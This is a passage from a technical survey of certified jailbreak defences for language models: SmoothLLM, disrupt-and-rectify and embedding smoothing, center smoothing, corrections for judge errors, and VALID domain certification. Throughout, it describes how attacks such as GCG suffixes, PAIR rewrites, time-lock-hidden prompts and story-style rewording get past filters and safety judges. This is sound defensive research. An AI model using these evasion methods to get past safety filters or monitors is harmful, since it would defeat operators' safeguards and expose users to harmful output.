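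The theorem is that for any such source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts that the filter cannot tell apart from the innocent ones. The harmful prompts make the model produce harmful output, and generating them takes about as much computation as generating the innocent ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method of hiding a message until someone has done a set amount of computation, which the model has time to do but the filter doesn't. The result depends on the widely held but unproved assumption that such puzzles exist. Two further theorems cover slower filters, whose running time can grow as any polynomial in the size of the problem. These theorems need weaker or more standard cryptographic assumptions, but they also assume a model built to cooperate with malicious users.

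Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that in cryptography, weaknesses that first looked artificial have repeatedly led to real attacks. The theorem shows that some models defeat every fast external filter, but it doesn't estimate how often filters fail on the models people use. It also doesn't rule out a filter as slow as the model, though they argue that an operator with a trustworthy filter that powerful could use it in place of the untrusted model. They also prove a companion result for filters that read the response. It applies when harm is itself hard to recognize, and it holds even for filters that run longer than the model.

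Ball and colleagues show that for some models, every fast filter fails to flag some harmful prompts. This does not contradict the erase-and-check theorem, which starts from prompts that the filter already flags.

The remaining option is to certify the response directly. Chen and colleagues describe a method that would run the language model on noisy copies of the prompt, have a judge label each response safe or unsafe, and apply the knapsack bound to the share of safe ones. They certify detectors instead because the guarantee for responses would be too weak. With masking noise at β = 0.25 and two changed tokens, the guaranteed share is at most 0.25², or 6.25%, even if every response to the original prompt is safe. That is far more than enough for a detector that flags a prompt when one copy in 22,000 looks harmful, but for a chatbot it would leave open the possibility that almost 94% of responses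 are unsafe.

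## SmoothLLM votes over generated responses

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), the most widely cited smoothing defence for chatbots, randomly perturbs copies of the prompt, has the model respond to each copy, and takes a vote over the responses. The paper also derives a formula for the probability that the vote defeats an attack. This formula gives a guarantee about responses and avoids the weak bound just described by assuming that attacks are fragile. Later papers call it a certificate, though it differs from the certificates described so far.

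### Perturb, respond, judge, vote

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. An automated search called GCG produces jailbreaks by appending a string of nonsense characters to the request. In tests by Robey and colleagues, these suffixes worked on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2, both open chat models. Randomly changing a tenth of the suffix's characters could bring the success rate below 1%.

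SmoothLLM exploits this fragility without needing to know whether a prompt contains such a suffix:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and change q% of the characters in each copy at random.
2. Have the model generate a response to each copy.
3. Have a judge label each response as a jailbreak or not.
4. Take the vote. The verdict is "jailbreak" if more than half of the responses have that label, so a tie counts as safe.
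5. Return a randomly chosen response whose label agrees with the verdict.

In its last step, SmoothLLM returns a "jailbreak" whenever such responses are in the majority, because the label also covers helpful answers to harmless questions. The judge used for GCG searched each response for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry", and counted every response without one as a jailbreak. In effect, the vote decides between answering and refusing, and a system that withheld every "jailbreak" would return only refusals.

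### k-instability and the binomial tail

The formula applies to a prompt made of a request G and a suffix S that together jailbreak the model. Robey and colleagues call the suffix k-unstable if the attack fails whenever k or more of the suffix's characters are changed and succeeds whenever fewer are.

Let α be the probability that one perturbed copy leads to a safe response. The algorithm perturbs the copies independently, so the number of safe responses has a binomial distribution. The vote succeeds if at least half of them are safe, which gives the defence success probability:

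DSP = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

With ten copies, the vote succeeds if at least five responses are safe. The probability of this is 0.994 when α is 0.8 and 0.15 when α is 0.3, and the latter is worse than using a single copy. With 20 copies, the probabilities become 0.9994 and 0.048, so extra copies help only when α is above one half.

The tie rule matters most when N is small. With two copies, one safe response is enough for SmoothLLM to return a safe response, which partly explains why a second query cut GCG's success on Llama 2 from 52% to about 3%.

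To get α from k, count the changed characters that land in the suffix. If the algorithm picks M of the prompt's m characters and the suffix has s characters, exactly i of the picks fall in the suffix with probability

C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M).

The attack fails if at least k of those i characters actually change. A random replacement from the 100-character alphabet matches the original one time in 100. The formula printed by Robey and colleagues mistakenly has C(M, i) in place of C(s, i); with C(M, i), the probabilities would not add up to one. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) uses the correct coefficient.

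The table below applies the corrected formula to ten copies of a prompt with 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. These were the average lengths for Llama 2.

| k | α with 5% of characters changed | Vote succeeds | α with 10% changed | Vote succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | over 99.9% | over 0.99 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 66% | 0.99 | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 0.01 | under 0.1% | 0.79 | 99% |
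| 12 | 0 | 0% | 0.10 | 0.1% |

With 5% of the characters changed, the same defence almost always stops a suffix that breaks after two changes but is useless against one that breaks after eight. An operator can change more characters, but the model then has to answer a more garbled prompt. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's score fell from 76.7% to between 64.3% and 70.3% with 5% of the characters changed and 20 copies, depending on the kind of change. With 20% changed, models sometimes replied that the prompt was a series of unrelated words.

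### A statement about fragile prompts

A certified radius covers every prompt within a stated distance, and an operator can compute it from the votes alone. The defence success probability covers only prompts that are k-unstable for a known k. To check whether a prompt is k-unstable, the operator would need to know how the model responds to thousands of altered versions of it and which part of the prompt is the suffix, which the operator doesn't know. The attacker chooses the suffix and would prefer one with a large k, and the proof sets no upper limit on k.

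Robey and colleagues acknowledge that k-instability is a simplifying assumption, and they use the formula mainly to choose N and q. The proof also requires that perturbing the request has no effect on whether the attack works. The definition of k-instability doesn't cover this, because it concerns an intact request followed by an altered suffix, while the algorithm perturbs the request as well.

Without the fragility assumption, the method from the previous pages gives a certified radius of zero here. It works only if the noise overwrites a changed character in more than half of the copies. With q at 10%, the noise overwrites any one of 168 characters in only 9.5% of them.

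The experimental results are much better than a radius of zero suggests. With swapped characters and more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both models, and a version of GCG adapted to the defence did no better. But Chen and colleagues stress that a failed attack gives only an upper limit on worst-case robustness, because a stronger attack may succeed. When they tried a stronger one on 50 harmful requests, models defended by SmoothLLM refused only 62% to 68%. They suspect that even these figures are too high, since random noise can hinder an attacker's search for a weakness without removing it.

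### Fitted decay curves

In November 2025, Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested k-instability directly. They changed increasing numbers of characters in attack prompts and measured how often the attacks still worked on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero, rather than dropping abruptly to zero at some k.

They therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, once the noise has changed at least k of its characters, the attack still works with probability at most ε. If X is the number of perturbed characters in the suffix, the chance that one copy leads to a safe response satisfies

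α ≥ (1 − ε) × Pr[X ≥ k],

and the binomial formula then gives the defence success probability as before. Setting ε to zero removes the tolerance for surviving attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra call the original guarantee overly conservative, but on this point it was too optimistic, since a positive ε lowers the bound. The original is conservative only about copies with fewer than k changes, all of which it counts as successful attacks.

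The measurements supply values for k and ε. For GCG on Llama 2 with swapped characters, the fitted success rate after i changes is

0.292e^(−0.376i) + 0.013.

In the worked example, an organization accepts an ε of 5%. The curve falls below 5% at six changes, so k is 6. With a 240-character prompt, a 100-character suffix and 24 perturbed characters, the probability that at least six changes land in the suffix is 0.978, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 0.929. The recommendation is ten copies for a defence success probability of 95%. By the formula, two copies would meet that target, and ten would fail about once in 50,000 attempts.

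Ten copies reduce the failure rate to one in 50,000 only if every attack has roughly the same chance of surviving. The curve averages over many attack prompts, but the binomial formula requires the value of α for each individual prompt. Suppose 5% of attacks survive every perturbation and the other 95% never survive one. The average is still 5%, but the vote fails on 5% of attacks no matter how many copies the operator adds.

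The curves are still useful for comparing attacks. The success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request in fluent language, generally falls more slowly than that of GCG and levels off higher. A few altered letters can ruin GCG's precise string of nonsense but rarely change what a sentence means. *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit by Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (August 2026), found that the guarantees do not cover prompts whose harmful content is the meaning of the whole prompt. Across six open models, such prompts succeeded 13.3% of the time without a defence and 15.2% with SmoothLLM.

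More such data would not produce a worst-case guarantee. The attack prompts in the sample came from two known methods, and the analysis assumes an attacker who does not adapt to the defence. A worst-case guarantee has to hold for the sturdiest suffix anyone could find, and a sample of ordinary attacks puts no limit on how sturdy that suffix could be. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the fitted numbers may not carry over to other models and attacks, and they advise operators to refit the curve for each combination. The refitted curve estimates how the defence performs against attacks like those measured.

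### Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing

SmoothLLM makes a model answer text unlike anything in its training data. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair step. The system first disrupts characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then rewrites the copy as normal text, for instance by correcting the spelling, translating or paraphrasing it. The judge labels each response as an acceptance or a refusal. If most are acceptances, the system answers the original prompt. Otherwise it returns one of the refusals.

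The guarantee again concerns the vote. If each copy leads to a refusal with probability

α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N)),

then the vote refuses with probability at least 1 − ε. (Here ε is the failure rate of the vote, not of a single copy.) The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of independent trials can stray from its expected value. For ten copies and a 95% success rate, the condition requires an α of at least 0.887. Lin and colleagues describe the bound as tight, but the exact binomial formula shows that about 0.70 is enough. With fewer than six copies, the required α exceeds 1, so the theorem gives no 95% guarantee for the two-copy version that they also test.

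Showing that α is large is harder and requires another assumption about attacks. Lin and colleagues assume that α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq, so that the refusal rate rises at least in proportion to the share of the prompt disrupted. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz condition limits how fast a function can change. It would therefore give an upper bound on the refusal rate, while the guarantee needs a lower bound. No property of language models ensures that every attack weakens at some minimum rate.

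They also argue that the repair step increases L because it changes the prompt further. But the repair could equally restore the attack. They respond that disruption affects a few words while the repair rewrites the whole prompt. They support this with examples and test results rather than a proof.

In those tests on Vicuna, the best version reduced GCG's success rate to zero and PAIR's to 20%, compared with 8.6% and 52% for SmoothLLM. Its accuracy on an instruction-following test was 36.7%, close to the undefended model's 38.1% and well above SmoothLLM's 19.8%. The remaining 20% for PAIR also shows the limits of the theorem, because the expected success rate would have been at most 5% if every PAIR prompt had met the condition for a 95% guarantee.

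### Discrete-continuous smoothing

*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* instead certifies an explicit perturbation set, without assuming that the attack is fragile. A token-count certificate treats every replacement as equally severe. But a language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and some replacements change the embedding much more than others. To account for this, the method selects a random subset of tokens and adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings. The certificate depends on both how many tokens change and how far their embeddings move.

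A simplified calculation shows why the distance helps. Suppose each copy shows the model 10 of a prompt's 100 tokens, and an attacker replaces one token. The replacement appears in 10% of the copies, so a certificate that only counts tokens must allow for a 10-percentage-point shift in the vote. Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the embeddings, and suppose the old and new tokens' embeddings are a distance σ apart. Their noisy versions overlap, so the replacement can change the result in at most 38% of the copies that include it, which limits the shift to 3.8 points. If the embeddings are very far apart, the limit is nearly 10 points again.

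However, embedding distance is only a rough guide to meaning. Words with close embeddings may be opposites, and a distant replacement may be harmless. The operator also needs access to the model's embeddings, whereas SmoothLLM works with any model that accepts prompts.

To cover suffixes, the method pads the prompt with dummy tokens, so that adding a suffix counts as replacing padding. This keeps all the prompts the same length, so they can be compared token by token without the mismatch that insertions cause. The guarantee covers any suffix text, but only if it fits in the padding.

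### The majority label and the emitted response

All these systems use voting. A classifier returns the winning label whatever its margin, so a majority is enough. A chatbot that returns one randomly drawn response needs more than a majority, because if "safe" wins with 51% of the vote, 49% of users still receive an unsafe response.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) defines risk as the probability that a generated response falls in a set of unsafe outputs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds a similar probability for a given prompt and model. In the target statement from the start, δ limits this risk. A certificate that the safe label keeps its majority shows only that δ is below one half.

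The same distinction applies to votes among several models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if a strict majority of models give the right verdict on every permitted input, their vote is also right on those inputs. The theorem requires discrete outputs such as labels. For generated text, the paper uses a separate argument based on averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting their verdicts.

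SmoothLLM narrows this gap by choosing among responses that the judge has already labelled. When the verdict is "safe", the returned response has passed the judge, so the defence success probability applies to what the user receives. However, that response answers a garbled version of the user's prompt.

Robey and colleagues also describe a variant that avoids garbled answers but gives up this link. The vote's result is "jailbreak" only if all N responses are jailbreaks. Otherwise the system returns the model's response to the unperturbed prompt, which for a k-unstable attack is by definition a jailbreak. GCG's reported success rates against this variant, between 0% and 2%, are hard to reconcile with this description, since the attack worked on 58% of requests to undefended Vicuna. The rates would make sense if they measured the vote rather than the returned response.

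Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing also answers the original prompt, but only after a vote to accept. Its guarantee covers votes to refuse, and the user receives a refusal after such a vote, so the guarantee still holds. The judge never checks the answer given after a vote to accept.

If the judge could detect harm instead of refusals, a simpler rule would do better than the majority vote. The system could return any response that passes the judge and decline to answer if none does. With α at 0.3 and ten copies, at least one response would pass 97% of the time and the system would decline the other 3%, whereas the majority vote succeeds 15% of the time. No response that fails the judge would reach the user, so the protection would depend entirely on the judge's accuracy.

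## Smoothing over responses with a distance or a judge

All the votes described so far count labels. Smoothing can also work directly on responses, given a distance that measures how different two responses are. The system then returns a typical response, and the certificate bounds how far an attacker can move it. Another approach uses a judge to sort responses into a few classes, then takes a vote over the classes. Its certificate is easier to interpret but depends on the judge's error rate.

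### Center smoothing

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) extends randomized smoothing to any model whose outputs have a distance between them, and names images, sets and language as examples. The smoothed system runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and returns the center of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. An output far outside the ball could be twice as far away without changing the result.

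The certificate limits how far this center can move when the input is altered. Let c be the center for the original input, and suppose a ball of radius s around c holds more than half of the outputs for every altered input in the perturbation set. Then the center for any of those altered inputs lies within 2s of c.

To see why, let c′ be the center of the smallest ball that contains at least half of an altered input's outputs. The ball of radius s around c contains more than half of those outputs, so the ball around c′ has a radius of at most s, and the two balls share at least one output. That output is within s of both centers. The centers are therefore at most 2s apart by the triangle inequality, which says that the direct distance between two points is never longer than the distance through a third.

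The Gaussian bound from image classifiers gives the value of s. If the attacker can change the image by a distance r, a ball that held more than Φ(r/σ) of the outputs before the change still holds more than half of them afterward. This threshold is 84% for r = σ and 97.7% for r = 2σ.

Finding the smallest ball exactly can be intractable, so Kumar and Goldstein approximate it:

1. Run the model on n noisy copies of the input.
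2. Pick the output with the smallest median distance to the others.
3. Check on n fresh copies that the ball around this output still holds about half of the outputs, and abstain if it does not.
4. Run the model on m further copies and find the radius s that holds the required share, with a margin for sampling error.
5. Certify a distance of 3s.

The factor is 3 instead of 2 because the chosen output may not be the true center. Any two outputs in a ball of radius t are at most 2t apart, so a ball around the chosen output needs at most twice the smallest possible radius.

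One experiment certifies a face detector, which draws a box around each face. The distance between two boxes is one minus their overlap. In the better of two settings, the median certified distance stayed below 0.2, so for a typical photograph, the box after an attack must overlap the original box by at least 80%. The other main experiments generate or reconstruct images, and none produces text.

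### Small distances and opposite meanings

A distance certificate preserves an output predicate only if every response within the certified distance satisfies it. The simplest distance for text is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced. In the cleaning example, replacing one word made safe advice dangerous.

The number of edits is a whole number, so s is either 0 or at least 1, and the practical certificate allows either no edits or at least three. Three edits are more than enough to make such a change. A certificate of zero edits would rule the change out, but it requires most noisy copies to produce the same response word for word, and 84% of them must do so to cover an image change of σ. In the earlier example of a model that picks the same token 99% of the time, only 37% of the responses were identical.

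Distances between embeddings tolerate rewording but can miss a reversal of meaning. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) finds that embedding similarity mainly reflects a text's topic and leaves out negation, so "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" count as similar. The usual measure, cosine distance, satisfies only a weaker form of the triangle inequality, which raises the certified distance from 3s to 10s. If the required share of responses lay within s = 0.1 of the chosen one, the certificate would allow a distance of 1, which is the cosine distance between unrelated (orthogonal) embeddings.

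*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) smooths the image encoder, the part of a model that turns an image into a list of numbers, and proves a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the encoder's outputs for the original and the attacked image. The language model then turns those numbers into text, and similar numbers do not guarantee equally safe responses.

Altered text prompts are harder to cover than altered images. Kumar and Goldstein note that their method does not depend on Gaussian noise, so an operator could hide random tokens instead of adding noise. In the earlier example, where each copy keeps 10 of 100 tokens, replacing five tokens can affect 41.6% of the copies. The ball would have to contain more than 91.6% of the responses, and each response would be written from only ten tokens of the prompt.

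A distance can be built to preserve a predicate, for example by setting the distance between two responses to 0 when a judge gives them the same verdict and 1 otherwise. Center smoothing allows this because its proof doesn't require different outputs to be a positive distance apart. A ball of radius 0 then contains every response with the same verdict as its center. The certificate guarantees an unchanged verdict whenever that verdict's share p exceeds Φ(r/σ), or equivalently whenever r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), the radius for a smoothed classifier.

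With this distance, center smoothing becomes a majority vote, except that it returns a response with the winning verdict instead of the verdict alone. The two kinds of distance can also be added. If the distance is the number of edited words plus 50 if the verdicts differ, any certified distance below 50 guarantees both the same verdict and a limit on the number of edited words.

### Harm labels, robot actions and clusters of meaning

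Seferis and colleagues use the judge in three ways, all without a distance. The simplest is to label each response harmful or harmless, as described earlier.

When a model controls a service robot, the classes are actions. The model may choose from a short list, such as moving forward, opening the gripper or turning left slowly, and the judge only has to correct typing errors in the output. The vote returns an action the robot can use, and the operator often wants the output to stay the same. The certificate does not show that the original action was right.

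The most general version groups answers by meaning. The system keeps a list of the answers it has seen, and a language model acting as judge checks whether each new answer is equivalent to one on the list. If it is, the system adds one to the listed answer's count. Otherwise, the system adds the new answer to the list. At the end, it returns the answer with the highest count.

This procedure needs equivalence to be transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. A judge may well break this rule. It could accept "take one or two tablets" as equivalent to both "take one tablet" and "take two tablets", but not accept those two as equivalent to each other. The groups then depend on the order in which the answers arrive, whereas the smoothing theorem assumes fixed classes.

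An operator can partly fix this by choosing one answer from a first batch and then counting how many answers on fresh copies match it. Matching the chosen answer is a fixed yes-or-no test, so the theorem applies. The certificate then shows that most answers to an altered image would still match the chosen one, but not that the answer the system returns for the altered image would match it. For example, the system could return "take one tablet" for the original image and "take two tablets" for the altered one if most answers were "take one or two tablets", which matches both. The triangle inequality rules out such cases in center smoothing, and for clusters of meaning it amounts to transitivity.

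All three versions add noise only to the image, so the certificate does not cover any change to the prompt, even of one word. This is enough for a robot with a camera and a fixed instruction, or for an assistant whose operator writes the prompt and takes images from the web, but not for a chatbot whose users write their own prompts. Seferis and colleagues suggest adding noise to the text embeddings, but leave changes to words and characters for future work.

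The joint certificates of Delattre and colleagues cover both, but only for a safety filter's label. When an attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the prompt, the average certified change was 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for smoothing the text alone. They attribute these low values to the prompts themselves, since changing one or two tokens often switches the filter's decision.

### The cost of sampling responses

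Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which is slow when each copy requires a full response. Seferis and colleagues estimate how much of the radius survives with fewer copies. With n copies, the average certified radius is roughly

1 − 1.64z/√n

times the radius that unlimited copies would give. Here z depends on the confidence level and is 3.29 for 99.9%. The formula gives 46% of the full radius with 100 copies, 83% with 1,000 and 95% with 10,000.

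This formula is an approximation, not a bound. It replaces the binomial distribution with a normal one and assumes that the winning class nearly always has at least 70% of the vote. It also uses the constant 1.64 for a factor that varies between about 1.3 and 2.5 as the winning share goes from 70% to 99.5%. The certificate does not depend on the formula, since it uses the exact Clopper–Pearson bound. The formula only helps an operator decide how many copies to run.

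The experiments used LLaVA 1.6, an open model that reads images and text, with Gemma 2 as the judge. The 40 test prompts asked for harmful content, such as instructions for robbing a bank, and came from an earlier study that altered images to make models comply. With σ = 0.5, the average radius with 100 copies was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 copies and about half of the radius with 10,000, close to the predicted 56% and 49%. The average radius with 10,000 copies was similar to that of image classifiers. For one of the prompts shown individually, the procedure could not certify a harmless majority because most responses were harmful. The results include certified radii and accuracies but no success rates for actual attacks.

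On four data-center processors, a batch of up to about 50 copies took 1.6 seconds, roughly as long as a single response, because the copies run in parallel. A hundred copies took 2.8 seconds and a thousand took 38. At that rate, the 100,000 copies used in the original image experiments would take about an hour per input, and the million that Kumar and Goldstein use by default would take more than ten hours. Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that a busy service may not have spare capacity to run the copies in parallel, since it already fills its batches with other users' requests. One certificate also still requires generating and judging a hundred responses.

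A filter that returns one label can also be slow. Delattre and colleagues report about 156 seconds for 10,000 copies on one newer processor when only the image can change, and about 500 seconds for the joint certificate. A faster variant takes 44 seconds but lowers the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55.

The reduction applies to certificates for a majority. Establishing that 99% of responses to the unaltered input pass the judge still requires the 688 copies calculated earlier.

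### When the judge makes mistakes

The vote counts verdicts, while the user cares about actual harm. Let p be the true share of harmless responses and q the share that the judge passes. Seferis and colleagues assume that the judge is wrong with probability ε, whichever kind of response it reads. The judge then passes a share of q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, and solving for p gives

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

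Putting the lower confidence bound for q into this formula gives a lower confidence bound for p. In the earlier example, 100 copies all passed, so q is at least 0.933 and the radius is 0.75. With ε = 0.05, the formula raises the bound on p to 0.981 and the radius to 1.04.

The formula gives a larger radius for a worse judge because it assumes that the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, and so adjusts the observed share upward. This is valid only if ε is the exact error rate. If 5% is only an upper limit and the judge is perfect, the radius of 1.04 is unjustified. The example itself gives reason to doubt that the rate is 5%, because a judge with that error rate would pass 100 harmless responses in a row less than 1% of the time.

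Seferis and colleagues also prove that if q is above one half, the corrected value is lowest at ε = 0, where it equals q. They conclude that any error rate below one half is harmless even when ε is unknown, since the operator can use the uncorrected radius.

That conclusion needs equal error rates in both directions. Let a be the share of harmful responses that the judge passes, and b the share of harmless responses that it flags. Then

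p = (q − a)/(1 − a − b),

which reduces to the previous formula when a and b both equal ε. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this version for estimating a model's accuracy. It comes from a 1978 method for correcting the results of medical screening tests.

Suppose the judge passes 30% of harmful responses and all harmless ones, and that 60% of responses pass overall. The share of harmless responses is (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 43%. Out of 1,000 responses, all 429 harmless ones pass, along with 171 of the 571 harmful ones, for a total of 600. The judge is wrong on only 17% of responses, but the majority vote comes out harmless even though most responses are harmful.

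In general, a true majority requires q to exceed (1 + a − b)/2. This threshold is one half when the error rates are equal, but 65% in the example.

Measured error rates are often unequal. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested four published safety judges on 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, then had a language model rewrite the responses as stories. The rewriting did not change how a human annotator labelled them. The table applies the formula to the judges' error rates, assuming that 60% of responses pass.

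| Judge | Harmful responses passed | Harmless responses flagged | True harmless share | True share, story style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 22% | 73% | 48% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 12% | 67% | 73% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 67% | 59% |

For three of the judges, the uncorrected vote is cautious on ordinary responses, because these judges flag harmless responses more often than they miss harmful ones. When the responses are written as stories, HarmBench makes the opposite error more often, passing 36% of harmful responses. ShieldGemma passes 70% of harmful stories, so a pass rate of 60% would not be evidence that any response was harmless.

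An operator can avoid the assumption of equal errors by setting b to zero, which always gives the lowest value of p:

p ≥ (q − a)/(1 − a).

This requires only an upper limit on a, the rate of missed harm. WildGuard missed one of 50 harmful responses, so, with 99.9% confidence, a is at most about 17%. With 100 unanimous passes, p is then at least 0.92 and the radius is 0.70 instead of 0.75. The combined confidence is 99.8%, since either estimate could be wrong. Even if a were 30%, the radius would be 0.65. A limited rate of missed harm therefore reduces the radius only slightly when the vote is nearly unanimous, provided that the rate applies to the responses being judged.

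### Error rates on attacked responses

A judge's average miss rate on a benchmark may not apply to a single prompt. The harmful responses to one prompt tend to resemble each other, so a judge that misses one of them may miss them all. Suppose a judge misses every harmful response to 10% of prompts and none for the others. Its average miss rate is 10%, but for an affected prompt a is 100%, and a unanimous vote that the responses are safe is no evidence that they are.

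*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar failure in a deployed multi-agent system that carries out transactions. The judge detected only about a fifth of the known defect patterns, and in one batch it reported no defects where human reviewers confirmed 23. When the judge reports no defects, the correction formula also estimates zero.

The judge's error rates also depend on which model wrote the responses. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured 1 − a − b, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, for judges that decided whether answers to biology questions were correct. For one judge, the value was 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the proportion of correct responses changes, but only if the judge's two error rates stay the same.

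An attacker can change the judge's error rates, and whether this matters depends on which image the operator certifies. If the operator certifies a trusted image in advance, the error rates have to hold only for responses to noisy copies of that image. Whether a response is truly harmful is a yes-or-no label, so the smoothing theorem extends the bound on p to every altered image within the radius, without using the judge again. With p at least 0.92, most responses are truly harmless for any altered image within a distance of 0.70.

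An operator who receives an image from a stranger is in a weaker position, because the image may already be the result of an attack. The attacker may then have influenced every response the judge reads. The certificate still guarantees that the majority verdict is stable around the received image, but error rates measured on ordinary responses no longer show whether the verdict is correct. Eiras and colleagues found that adding harmless text around a harmful response could make some judges miss most or all of the harm.

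*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with 6,642 human labels collected for responses that four open models gave to harmful requests, most of them altered by one of several known attacks. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges often performed close to chance. For one judge, the probability of ranking a random harmful response above a random harmless one was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, where guessing gives 0.5. Even when the judges all agreed, they were not reliably right, so adding more judges to the vote would not solve the problem.

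These results probably understate how accurate judges would be in a smoothed system. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. A judge in a smoothed system would also score those refusals. The study still covers the difficult cases, where a model appears to comply without giving real help or gives help in an unusual form.

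When a judge performs near chance, even well-measured error rates are of little use. As a + b approaches 1, the denominator in the formula for p approaches zero, so small errors in a or b produce large errors in the estimate of p. If a and b are both 45% and half of the responses are harmless, an error of two percentage points in a moves the estimate of p by about ten points. Fiedler finds the same amplification when an evaluator measures a judge's error rates on one model and reuses them for another. In one case, the corrected scores ranked the less accurate of two models first with high confidence.

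## VALID bounds off-topic responses for every possible prompt

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) introduces VALID, a method that needs no judge and covers every possible prompt instead of a perturbation set. But VALID bounds the probability of each off-topic response separately, and those bounds can be tiny even when off-topic responses are common.

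VALID is meant for chatbots with a narrow job, such as answering health questions. People may use such a bot as a free general assistant, which costs its operator money, or attack it to get text that embarrasses the operator. In the paper's example, a health chatbot refuses to help with tax fraud, then offers a five-point plan when the user adds a string of symbols to the request.

### Certificates for one response and for a forbidden set

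An atomic certificate limits the probability of one exact response y. A system M has an atomic certificate ε_y for y if

M(y|x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x,

where M(y|x) is the probability that M returns y when it receives x. A domain certificate ε covers a set of forbidden responses, and it holds if each response in the set has an atomic certificate of at most ε.

An operator can leave some off-topic responses out of the forbidden set. Emde and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone would want to elicit a response and whether it could do harm. Nobody would want a health chatbot to repeat "The sky is blue" three times, and the response would do no harm, so the operator can leave it out. A love poem is harmless too, but an operator may still forbid it because requests for poetry use up computing time. Nobody can list a whole forbidden set, so Emde and colleagues certify a finite collection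 of off-topic texts and treat it as a sample of the rest.

### The guide model and the rejection rule

VALID combines a capable general model L with a small guide model G, which its developers train from scratch on nothing but on-topic text. The guide assigns a probability G(y) to the response alone and never receives the prompt. The system works as follows:

1. L draws a response y to the prompt x.
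2. The system counts the response's tokens, N, and computes L(y|x) and G(y).
3. If log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) ≤ kN, the system returns y.
4. Otherwise it draws again. After T rejected draws, it abstains.

The operator chooses k, the number of bits per token by which L's probability may exceed the guide's. With k = 2, L may give tokens up to four times the guide's probability on average.

The proof takes a few lines. Fix a prompt x and a response y. If y fails the test for this prompt, the system never returns it. If y passes, then L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN)·G(y). Each draw produces y with probability L(y|x), and there are at most T draws, so in both cases

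M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN)·T·G(y).

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bound is the same for all prompts. Smoothing needs a radius because it infers the votes on an altered prompt from the votes on the original. VALID instead tests each response against the prompt it receives, without reference to an original, and no prompt can change the guide's probability.

If the guide gives each token of a 20-token off-topic response a probability of 2⁻⁶, it gives the whole response a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰. With k = 2 and T = 1, the bound is 2⁴⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁰, less than one in 10²⁴. The table shows what happens as an attacker varies the prompt.

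| L's probability per token | L's probability for the response | Test | Chance that the system returns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Fails | 0 |
| 1/2 | 2⁻²⁰ | Fails | 0 |
| 1/16 | 2⁻⁸⁰ | Passes | 2⁻⁸⁰ |
| 1/32 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | Passes | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |

An ordinary attack tries to make the unwanted response as likely as possible, but VALID rejects responses that are too likely under L. Emde and colleagues use the example "The cow drinks milk". If VALID rejects this sentence as an answer to "What does a cow drink?", it will also reject it after "Repeat after me: The cow drinks milk", which makes the sentence more likely still. The attacker has to find a prompt that makes the response unlikely enough to pass, and then hope that L produces it anyway.

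The check also takes little compute. With T = 1, it requires one response from L and one pass through a small model, while smoothing over responses requires at least a hundred responses per prompt.

### One forbidden response and any forbidden response

The target statement from the start limits the total probability of all bad responses. Adding up the atomic certificates would give such a limit, but it can be too large to be useful. If 2¹⁰⁰ forbidden responses each have a bound of 2⁻⁸⁰, like the one above, the sum is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻⁸⁰ = 2²⁰, or about a million, and no probability exceeds 1. Emde and colleagues derive the summed bound but call it intractable, because the forbidden set is exponentially large and hard to describe. They report the largest single bound instead.

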